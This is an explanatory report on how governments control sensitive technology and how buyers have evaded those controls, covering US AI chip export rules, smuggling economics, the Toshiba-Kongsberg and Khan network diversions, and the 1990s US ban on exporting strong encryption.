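# How controls on hardware and technology have been evaded, and what this means for AI chips and model weights

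## How technology controls work and how they are evaded

Technology controls are the rules and devices by which governments try to keep sensitive equipment, software and know-how from rival states, armed groups and criminals. Export controls, the best-known kind, forbid anyone to send a listed item, or knowledge about it, abroad without government permission. Many listed items are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, so a government cannot simply ban their trade. US export controls cover weapons, dual-use goods and technology, and nuclear materials (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

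The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the dual-use side of that system. Since October 2022, its most disputed rules have been those meant to keep AI chips from China. Buyers have tried to evade technology controls for as long as governments have imposed them, and the older cases are some of the best evidence of how well the AI rules are likely to work.

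### Chips, servers and model weights

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. It does huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does fewer, more varied tasks. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each. Limits on that score help to decide which chips need a licence.

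A server is a complete computer, commonly with eight AI chips in one chassis, along with memory, networking and cooling. Large buyers order servers more often than loose chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites press reports of one smuggler's order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The order was worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip.

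Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. The weights are stored as computer files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

### Four kinds of control

Most controls start from a list of goods. BIS publishes the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical properties, and an exporter must apply for a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. Because the list relies on these properties, an engineer can sometimes design a product that falls just outside it.

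Other controls depend on who the buyer is or how the product will be used. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) restricts certain sales for military purposes, or to military users, in countries including China, Burma and Cambodia. The law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 advanced chips have needed a licence if the buyer is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that exporters may not supply without a licence. How much a listing restricts sales depends on how BIS treats the licence applications. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts more than 2,100 licences granted for listed companies under the Biden administration, and 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A listing does not automatically cover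 a firm's affiliates. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to include them, suspended it in November, and has now prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Limits on publishing knowledge are harder to police, since knowledge leaves the country whenever someone posts it online or emails it to a colleague abroad. US officials have applied such limits to encryption software and to design files for guns. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The bureau never enforced the control, which did not cover weights that a developer had already published.

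Technical locks build the limit into the product. For example, some programs run only with a key from their vendor, and in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on such keys. The leading proposal for AI chips is location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is after its sale.

### One licensed sale, from order to inspection

An American manufacturer needs a licence to export servers with Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than the H100, to a company in mainland China. BIS has considered such applications case by case since January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists some of the conditions, including third-party testing in the United States, checks on the customer and safeguards against remote access.

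The application must also include an end-user statement, which declares who will use the goods and for what. BIS's *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* requires one for any computer that needs a licence for China, whatever its price, and for most other licensed goods in orders over $50,000. China's Ministry of Commerce issues the statement under its seal. Buyers in Hong Kong do not need the ministry's statement.

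In other countries, the buyer provides its own assurance. *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a signed statement for some major defence equipment, and BIS can ask for one in other cases. The signer must have personal knowledge of the facts and authority over the goods. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* provides the wording, in which the buyer states whether it will use, process, resell or re-export the goods, promises not to pass them on in breach of the rules, and acknowledges that lying can lead to a fine or prison. According to the same text, a printed letterhead is not evidence of the signer's identity, the destination or the use.

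The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then weighs the item, its use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence the bureau holds. *§ 750.3 Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies* gives the Defense, Energy and State departments the right to review applications too. Cases not resolved within 90 days go to the president. BIS says it processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in an average of 62 days.

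After the goods arrive, an official may conduct an end-use check, a visit to confirm that they are at the location listed in the paperwork. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the three possible ratings. "Favorable" means that the buyer is complying. "Unfavorable" means that something is wrong, such as diversion, the sending of goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

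A dishonest buyer can evade controls at each stage, and the most useful point is before anyone applies for a licence. If a front company (a firm that poses as the real buyer) places the order from a country to which exports need no licence, the exporter has no reason to apply and no official reviews the sale. Until November 2026, for example, BIS enforced no general licence requirement for AI chips bound for Malaysia or Singapore. If the exporter does apply, the end-user statement may name a false user or purpose. Smugglers can also disguise the cargo. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys. Once goods reach the declared address, the buyer can still send them elsewhere.

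End-use checks are the only control in which an official sees the goods, and officials make few of them. BIS completed 1,840 worldwide in fiscal 2025, 54 of them before shipment. For China and Hong Kong, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 174 checks after delivery in fiscal 2024, against 1,786,369 exports, or about one for every ten thousand. This ratio makes the system look weaker than it is, because the total includes harmless goods and BIS staff pick out high-risk shipments to check. But BIS followed up poorly. Of the 642 checks it approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its records, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. A separate audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), covering the controls on Russia and Belarus, found weaknesses in how BIS chooses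 which shipments to check.

### Evasion, lawful workaround and substitution

Evasion means breaking a control while hiding the breach. The servers labelled as tea are an example.

A lawful workaround gives the buyer what a control was meant to deny while complying with its wording. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, specifically for export to China (Free Malaysia Today, *The US-China chip war in dates*, 2025). For a time, the company could legally sell it there without a licence.

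Substitution means making or buying an uncontrolled replacement. Beijing reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying the H20 in 2025 and pushed them towards domestic chips, according to GPS Daily's *The US-China chip war in dates*. The replacement may be poor. CNAS counted 22 notable AI models that had been built exclusively in China by 2025 and whose training hardware was publicly known. Only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

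Evasion, workarounds and substitution each call for a different response. More inspectors and heavier fines help against evasion but not against workarounds, which take a new rule to close. BIS issued such a rule in November 2026 after complaints that Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centres (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Substitution is harder to address, because tighter controls give buyers more reason to develop replacements.

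### US chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has expanded its chip rules "in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. That note, Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) and BIS's own notices give the main steps:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips, supercomputer products and chipmaking equipment to China.
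- October 2023: BIS widens the chip limits and, from November, covers firms with Chinese headquarters wherever they operate.
- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that also covers some model weights.
- April 2025: Washington tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China.
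- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: Nvidia says that the government will license H20 sales.
- January 2026: BIS drops its presumption of denial for chips such as the H200 and reviews applications case by case.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences where foreign data centres rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms, and for chip sales to five more countries.

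### When smuggling pays

A broker who smuggles for money can work out roughly whether the trade is worthwhile. Let V be the value of the goods, m the markup that the buyer pays on top, p the chance that the authorities stop a shipment, and F the penalty if they do. A shipment that gets through earns the broker mV. A shipment that the authorities stop costs the broker both the goods and the penalty, V + F. On average, smuggling pays if

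(1 − p)mV > p(V + F)

which is the same as

p < mV / (mV + V + F).

With a markup of 50% and a penalty equal to the value of the goods, the right-hand side is 0.5 / 2.5, so smuggling loses money on average once the authorities stop more than 20% of shipments. If each shipment is worth $10 million, four successes earn a profit of $20 million and one failure costs $20 million. If the broker loses only the goods, the break-even point rises to 33%. A penalty of four times the value lowers it to 9%.

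F should include only penalties that are actually paid. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, but its biggest settlements were with American companies that have offices and assets within reach of a US court. BIS fined Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, $95 million in 2025, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, $252 million in 2026. A shell company, which has little or no business of its own, can close before a fine arrives. If only one stopped shipment in ten leads to a penalty, the average F in the example falls to a tenth of V, and the authorities would have to stop 31% of shipments to make the trade unprofitable.

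The condition also assumes that the buyer cares about the price, but a government that wants chips for a weapons programme may not. With F equal to V, a broker who loses half of all shipments still breaks even at a markup of 200%, and a state buyer can pay that. Against such a buyer, enforcement may only raise the cost and slow delivery. The condition can also understate the broker's risk, because it treats each shipment separately when in practice one seizure can expose a whole network.

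### Five features that decide how well a control holds

The same calculation gives very different results for a gun file and a rack of servers. Five features of the item and its market explain most of the differences between cases.

- Whether anyone can copy the item at no cost. Customs officers who seize a server leave the buyer one server short. Seizing one copy of a file achieves very little if another copy exists.
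- How many sellers there are. Officials call this foreign availability: how easily a buyer can get the item from sellers outside the control. One country's ban on a product with twenty foreign makers mostly moves the orders elsewhere.
- How many units the evader needs. Suppose a control defeats nine attempts in ten. Someone who needs a single file and tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting it, while a buyer who orders 10,000 chips through many small shipments ends up with about 1,000.
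- Whether the item needs support after the sale. A machine that depends on spare parts, software updates or visiting engineers keeps its owner in contact with the seller, who can cut the owner off.
- Who is in a position to notice. That may be the manufacturer, a bank, a freight company or the landlord of a data centre, and it matters whether that party knows what to look for and has a reason to report it. AI chip companies typically lack the defence industry's long experience of exporting sensitive goods, CNAS points out.

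## Equipment diverted to the Soviet Union and to secret nuclear programmes

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. By the mid-1980s its fifteen members were Japan and most of NATO. They kept secret lists of nuclear items, weapons and dual-use goods, and a member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items to the Soviet Union needed the consent of all the others.

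CoCom had almost no means of making a member comply. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty and no penalties. It had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and each government enforced the lists through its own licensing office and customs service. A government could also allow a sale without asking CoCom. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and Washington agreed because French firms already sold similar ones there. France had never sought CoCom's approval for those sales. CoCom then refused the American sale because France had not admitted to supplying anything comparable.

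Soviet agencies worked hard to get round the lists. US intelligence identified more than 30,000 samples of Western equipment and well over 400,000 documents that Soviet agents acquired in the five years to 1982. Most of the material was American, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine the agents got most of it in Western Europe and Japan. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* recounts how KGB officers had used the relaxed trade of the 1970s to set up front companies. By 1984 the director of the CIA, William Casey, was warning of networks of such companies that posed as legitimate foreign customers, bought goods and passed them on (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*).

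### Richard Müller's computers

Richard Müller, a West German dealer, controlled several such companies. In 1983 one of them, in South Africa, obtained a VAX-11/782, a powerful computer made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. US officials believed that the Soviet Union wanted it for designing microchips. The United States had licensed the export to South Africa, and the computer went there before being shipped to Europe. That November, at Washington's request, West German customs officers took some of the containers off a ship in Hamburg, and Swedish officers seized others at Helsingborg. Müller escaped arrest.

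Müller's front company passed the licensing review because the named user existed on paper and the declared destination was acceptable. CoCom's safeguard against this was a certificate in which the buyer's government confirmed that the goods had arrived and promised that nobody would re-export them without its approval. The certificate worked only if that government took part and applied it carefully. South Africa and Sweden were both outside CoCom, and Wrubel lists Sweden, along with Austria and Switzerland, as a regular route for diverted goods.

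### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker in which the electronics company Toshiba held 50.8%, supplied the Soviet Union directly rather than through a third country. Around the end of 1979, Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade agency with KGB connections, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm in Moscow, to find a supplier of large computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal to a programmed shape. Cutting a curved propeller blade requires a machine that can control many axes, or separate movements, at once. The Soviet buyers wanted nine axes, but CoCom allowed only two.

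In 1981 they signed contracts worth about $17 million for four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a weapons company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the electronic controllers for about $2 million more. Wako Koeki was already under scrutiny for its trade with Vietnam, so a much bigger trading house, C. Itoh, handled the export. *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, found that the Soviet side had named Kongsberg as the supplier it wanted and insisted on equipment above the legal limit.

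Toshiba Machine falsely told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, the TDP 70/110, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad, and Kongsberg falsely declared a two-axis version of its controller. Customs officers in both countries checked the papers but had no capacity to inspect machinery, so they did not detect the false descriptions. The machines went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where two were installed by December 1983. A further $10.7 million contract that year covered four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

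The diversion was not especially discreet. Over eighteen months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to inspect them. It was not Kongsberg's only offence. Norwegian police concluded that the company had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, most of which could control only one more axis than the rules allowed. Wicken attributes this partly to a need for money, since the computer division was close to bankruptcy, and partly to a belief among many European engineers that CoCom's rules existed to protect American industry.

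### How the sale came out

Hitori Kumagai, who ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office, knew the full details of the sale. After the firm dismissed him, he allegedly threatened to reveal them unless he was paid. He wasn't paid, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the sale together from a series of clues. King's College London accepts that both accounts may be true.

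The letter did not settle the matter. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld, reports that Japan denied the allegations about the machines when the United States raised them in 1986. That December a senior Pentagon official presented better intelligence, but Japan rejected the complaint, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway began a serious investigation, but Japan admitted the violation only after the story reached the American press in April.

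Toshiba hired two law firms to investigate. The American lawyer in charge told The Christian Science Monitor that executives "at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine had authorised the sales. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* reports that records were burned and whistle-blowers stifled.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million in sales, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and the chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager. Both governments strengthened their licensing systems. Norway had six officials supervising export licences at the time. Japan promised to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80.

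Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions, arguing that helping Japan and Norway improve their controls would do more good. American companies also lobbied against sanctions because they depended on Toshiba's components. Congress passed sanctions anyway in August 1988, as part of a trade act. Its negotiators had agreed in the spring on three-year bans on US government purchases from Toshiba and on all imports from Toshiba Machine (Los Angeles Times' *Japan said it believed that U.S. proposals* (1988)).

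By the broker's arithmetic in the previous section, this was a heavy penalty. The lost Japanese exports alone were worth nearly six times the nine-axis contract, although this compares lost sales with the contract's sales value, not its profit. But the penalty depended on an aggrieved employee writing a letter, which the managers had little reason to expect in 1981.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

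Congress was angry because the machines were said to have made Soviet submarines quieter. The US Navy tracked the submarines mainly by listening for them, using seabed microphones, ships and aircraft, and by the mid-1980s it was finding this much harder. American politicians said the machines had cut the submarines' noise to a twentieth. A common estimate of the cost of new detection equipment was $30 billion. King's College London found damage claims from $1 billion to $100 billion, so it is hard to treat any of the figures as a measurement.

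Japan disputed the American account at the time, and the dates support Japan's position. Cote, a historian of anti-submarine warfare, writes in a study hosted by the Federation of American Scientists that the Victor III was the first Soviet submarine whose quietness surprised the US Navy. The Soviet Union first deployed it in 1978, and the Navy understood its significance by 1981. The first Toshiba machine in Leningrad did not start working until late 1983.

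Wicken collected evidence that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter over a longer period. Norwegian defence researchers believed that the Soviet Union had halved its submarines' noise every three years or so since the late 1960s, through many small changes to hulls, engines and propellers. At that rate, noise falls to one-twentieth in about thirteen years, so the trend alone could have produced the whole reduction that politicians blamed on Toshiba. Soviet scientists had published the key work on quiet propeller shapes by 1974. Most of a nuclear submarine's noise probably came from its machinery, which a better propeller would not make quieter.

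The machines still mattered. According to Cote, they let Soviet yards make the swept-back propellers that removed one of the last sounds by which the U.S. Navy could find a Victor III. The next class, the Akula, combined such propellers with the earlier improvements and was nearly as quiet as American submarines. The machines also sped up production. Soviet workers could finish a quiet propeller by hand, but only slowly, and the fleet had about 300 submarines. As the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) points out, a navy can fit a new propeller to an old submarine, whereas most other silencing has to be built in from the start. One or two machines could therefore affect a whole fleet.

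Some US officials came to think that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and that the more famous nine-axis machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers. Either way, the sale probably spread quiet propellers through the fleet faster than hand-finishing would have, and it helped the Akula, but it did not start the quieting of Soviet submarines. One Pentagon official's estimate that the Soviet Union gained seven to ten years in propeller development looks too high, because the country already knew which shapes it wanted.

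### The Khan network as a supply chain

Four machines were enough to make a difference in Leningrad, but a secret uranium-enrichment plant needs hundreds of thousands of parts, so the network that supplied them had to work more like a manufacturing business.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took Urenco's designs for gas centrifuges, machines that separate out the kind of uranium used in reactors and bombs, back to Pakistan. Pakistan built its own enrichment plant with parts and tools from European engineering firms. From the late 1980s, Khan and his associates used the same contacts to sell centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran, North Korea and Libya.

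Libya's order was the most ambitious. Khan agreed to supply a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which meant buying or making about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. He also supplied uranium gas and a weapon design.

Each participant did a limited part of the work. European engineers, including the Swiss engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, contributed expertise and equipment. A group of engineers and businessmen in South Africa worked on another part of the plant. In Dubai, a Sri Lankan businessman, B. S. A. Tahir, placed orders and received goods through trading companies, and the network used the city to store and forward its goods. A factory in Malaysia, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), made many of the centrifuge parts.

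SCOPE belonged to a petroleum-services group and made precision parts for cars and for the oil and gas industry. Its managers said they had believed the Dubai order was also for oil and gas, and Malaysian police accepted this. The police report, reproduced by Iran Watch, emphasises that the parts could not form a complete centrifuge on their own. That is true but not very reassuring. RUSI's figures imply about a hundred parts per machine, and SCOPE made fourteen kinds of component, according to Time. American officials insisted that those components had no use except in enrichment. An expert might have recognised the finished parts, but nobody in Malaysia had the job of checking them, and the country did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010.

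The other authorities saw even less. In Dubai the network relabelled the Malaysian crates "used machinery" before moving them to another ship. European officials saw sales of general-purpose equipment to a trading hub that bought a great deal of it. A licensing officer could reasonably have approved any one of these transactions based on its paperwork.

### The seizure of the BBC China

Intelligence services could see the whole operation because they had people inside it. According to American officials cited by OODA Loop, the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory, and spy satellites followed the cargo to Dubai. Urs Tinner, who supervised production at SCOPE, later said on Swiss television that he had worked with the agency. On 4 October 2003 the German-owned ship BBC China, bound for Libya, docked at Taranto in Italy, where the authorities removed five containers. The cargo was the factory's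 fourth shipment.

CIA and MI6 officers briefed the head of Malaysia's Special Branch only after that, on 10 November (Malaysia Police, 2004). The Malaysian government thus learned from foreign intelligence officers, five weeks after the seizure, about parts made in its own country.

Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up its weapons programmes. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* credits the seizure with spurring Muammar Gaddafi to do so, but it cannot have been the only cause, since Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States that March. In a September 2004 raid in South Africa, police found trunks full of designs from Khan's laboratory and a videotape of its inner workings.

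Few of those involved spent long in prison. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and he lived under house arrest until a court freed him in 2009. Malaysian officials repeatedly said Tahir had broken no regulations (Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested*), but in May 2004 they detained him under a security law that required no trial. They released him in 2008. A South African court gave Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer, a fully suspended eighteen-year sentence. A Swiss court convicted the Tinners in 2012, but the sons had already spent enough time in custody to cover their sentences. Prosecutors had to work with laws written for single illegal exports, and intelligence services held much of the best evidence and did not want it used in court.

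President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a voluntary arrangement in which governments cooperate to stop and search suspicious cargo, in May 2003. That was months before the seizure, although the initiative is often described as a response to the Khan affair. His administration then presented the seizure as an early success of the initiative. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of the Khan network, in April 2004. It obliges every member state to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups, and to maintain export controls on related materials. The resolution was aimed at the lack of such controls, which had left SCOPE's exports unregulated, but a state can pass the required laws without having port staff who can recognise a centrifuge part.

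### Could controls have stopped a state that builds its own?

Closing such gaps helps only if buyers cannot make the equipment themselves. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that many can. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 21 centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. The basic gas centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and manufacturing tools have since improved and information has spread. He thinks even many developing countries now have the skill to build one without foreign help. He told MIT News that existing controls would not have stopped past programmes. He concludes that governments should address the political reasons states want nuclear weapons.

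Kemp worries that controls will lead states to design and make their own machines instead of importing them. Such states also leave fewer traces than Khan's customers did, because they send no orders to Dubai and no containers through Taranto. A policy that pushes states away from the market may therefore make their programmes harder to find.

Defenders of controls reply that they delay nuclear programmes. Libya had money and a supplier willing to sell it everything, and still had no working plant when the BBC China docked. Iran obtained designs and sample parts from the network in 1987 but announced its first enriched uranium only in 2006. Bad management and a diplomatic suspension also contributed to that nineteen-year delay. Even so, delay is useful if a country's politics can change in the meantime, as Libya's did. Programmes that depend on imports also make purchases that intelligence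 services can track, which is how they found Khan's customers.

The two sides are partly talking about different countries. Kemp's evidence is strongest for states with competent engineers and patience, while the case for controls is strongest for states like Libya that have cash but little industry. The two sides disagree mainly over how many states are in each group and how long a state that cannot import would take to build a simple machine that works well enough. Peter Jenkins, a commentator sympathetic to Kemp, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have been divided over supply and demand since 1945, and he doubts that one article will end the argument.

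Kemp's argument also depends on the centrifuge being unusually easy to build. Much richer programmes have failed with other enrichment methods. According to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, an American effort to enrich uranium with lasers ended in 1999 after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion. Fewer programmes would be able to get around controls on such a difficult technology by building their own.

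### The two cases on the five features

| Feature | Propeller machines for the Soviet Union | Centrifuge plant for Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Free to copy? | No | Designs yes, parts no |
| Sellers | Few | Many workshops able to make single parts |
| Units needed | Eight machines, perhaps fewer | About a million parts |
| Support after sale | Five-year service contract | Heavy reliance on the network's expertise |
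| Who could notice | Staff of the exporters, licensing officials | Engineers who knew centrifuges |

The machine tools were hard to control because so few were needed, even though only a handful of companies sold them. Suppose that officials have a one-in-five chance of catching each shipment. A buyer who needs two shipments gets both through 64% of the time, while a buyer who needs twenty gets them all through about 1% of the time, and a single seizure may expose the rest. Libya needed many shipments, although each of its parts was much easier to buy than a machine tool.

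Norway and Japan did not cut off servicing for the Leningrad machines until 1987. By then the earliest had been running for more than three years and the installation engineers had long since gone home. If the governments had known about the machines in 1983, withholding the engineers might have done more damage than any fine.

Official checks failed in both cases. No licensing officer in Tokyo asked why an electricity project needed a giant milling machine. Instead, a salesman who had lost his job and an engineer on the production line exposed the diversions.

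## The export ban on strong encryption

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption from the early Cold War until January 2000. By the 1990s, this meant trying to control software that anyone could copy for free and send abroad over a telephone line, whereas the Soviet Union had needed ships, installation engineers and false paperwork to get its milling machines.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scrambling method, or algorithm, is often public. The secrecy comes from the key, which is a long number. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

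### Why the State Department listed encryption as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, armies, diplomats and spies were almost the only users of strong encryption. The State Department put all of it on the Munitions List, which also covers tanks and body armour. It did so on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and could read fewer of them if foreigners encrypted well.

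According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), the listing meant that an exporter needed a separate licence for each customer, which took weeks or months, and a company that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer was. The Commerce Department considered whether dual-use goods were available abroad, but the law on munitions made no such allowance, so officials could refuse a sale even if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

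Encryption spread beyond the military in the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published IBM algorithm with a 56-bit key, to protect its own unclassified data. Around the same time, academics including Diffie invented public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The NSA wanted legal control over such research, but a committee set up to study the problem proposed only that researchers submit their papers voluntarily.

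The government could still control exports, and those controls also affected the American market. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing a strong version for home and a weak one for export was expensive, the two had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the weaker product. Many companies therefore left strong encryption out altogether.

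In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, reached a compromise that gave quick export approval to products using either of two RSA algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. The deal also had drawbacks for the NSA, whose equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second and could not do so if they were even weakly encrypted. Diffie and Landau think that 40-bit encryption on a few percent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier to the NSA.

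### How long the weak keys lasted

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a session encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Someone had posted the session online as a challenge. Doligez tried keys until one worked, without finding a flaw in the algorithm. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and he used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to search a little over half of them in eight days, or roughly 800,000 keys a second.

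A thief would be unlikely to spend eight days on one credit card number, and the next session would have needed another search. But the search used ordinary computers that a university department might own, and an intelligence service could afford far more.

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, and Doligez's computers would have needed about 2,900 years to try them all. But in July 1998 a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. The machine cost less than $250,000 and used custom chips to test about 88 billion keys a second.

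| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at the speed of Doligez's computers | Full search at the speed of the EFF machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 16 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 2,900 years | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years | about 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search succeeds halfway through. The EFF machine could attack only DES, so its other two figures just show the scale.

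Two months after the EFF's demonstration, the government relaxed the rules for products with keys of up to 56 bits. By then customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys. As Diffie and Landau point out, very strong encryption seemed to cost no more to build or run than weak encryption, so buyers saw no reason to accept shorter keys.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed giving Americans stronger encryption that the government could still decrypt. The Clipper chip was a tamper-resistant chip for telephones and similar devices that used Skipjack, an 80-bit algorithm designed by the NSA. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a block of data containing the key for that conversation, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. The government held a copy of every chip's unique key, split between federal agencies. Investigators with authority to tap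 the line could combine the parts, decrypt the block and listen. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a later account by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, describes this arrangement, which was called *key escrow*.

In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype card that used the same scheme. The receiving chip had to check that the block of data was genuine, but the check value was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities. A modified device could generate meaningless blocks until one happened to pass. Its user could then encrypt with the NSA's strong algorithm without giving the government a usable key. The flaw let users block the police access that the scheme was designed to provide, though it did not expose their messages to eavesdroppers.

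AT&T played the result down. The card that Blaze tested was for stored files and email, where a user has time to prepare a false block, whereas a telephone call happens in real time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had issued the standard, stressed in its reply that the scheme was voluntary for the private sector and would give Americans privacy that they lacked (NIST (1994)). Both points were fair, but the scheme found few customers, and foreign companies had little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held.

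The administration tried again in 1996, calling it "key recovery" because "key escrow" had acquired a bad reputation. Companies could export DES products fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop systems that allowed access to the keys. The government abandoned this policy too before the two years ended.

### PGP on the internet and in print

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, because he feared that Congress was about to require government access to encrypted messages. A 1991 Senate bill included a non-binding statement calling for such access. PGP combined well-known published algorithms and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed.

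In June 1991 Zimmermann gave the program to two friends, who put it online. At his request, one of them marked a posting "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann says he thought this tag controlled where the message went, when it was only a label. Volunteers from several countries helped with the next version, which came out in September 1992 in about ten foreign languages.

The US Customs Service then investigated Zimmermann for about three years. His *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, written for another man's lawsuit, recounts that officers detained and questioned him at an airport near Washington in 1994 and refused him a lawyer. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges and declined to explain why. One of them warned people in a newspaper against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", a remark that McCullagh (1996) forwarded to a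 cryptographers' mailing list. Proving intent would have been an obstacle, since Zimmermann had not sent PGP abroad himself. He writes in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) that he had always wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so, because it would have helped the prosecutor.

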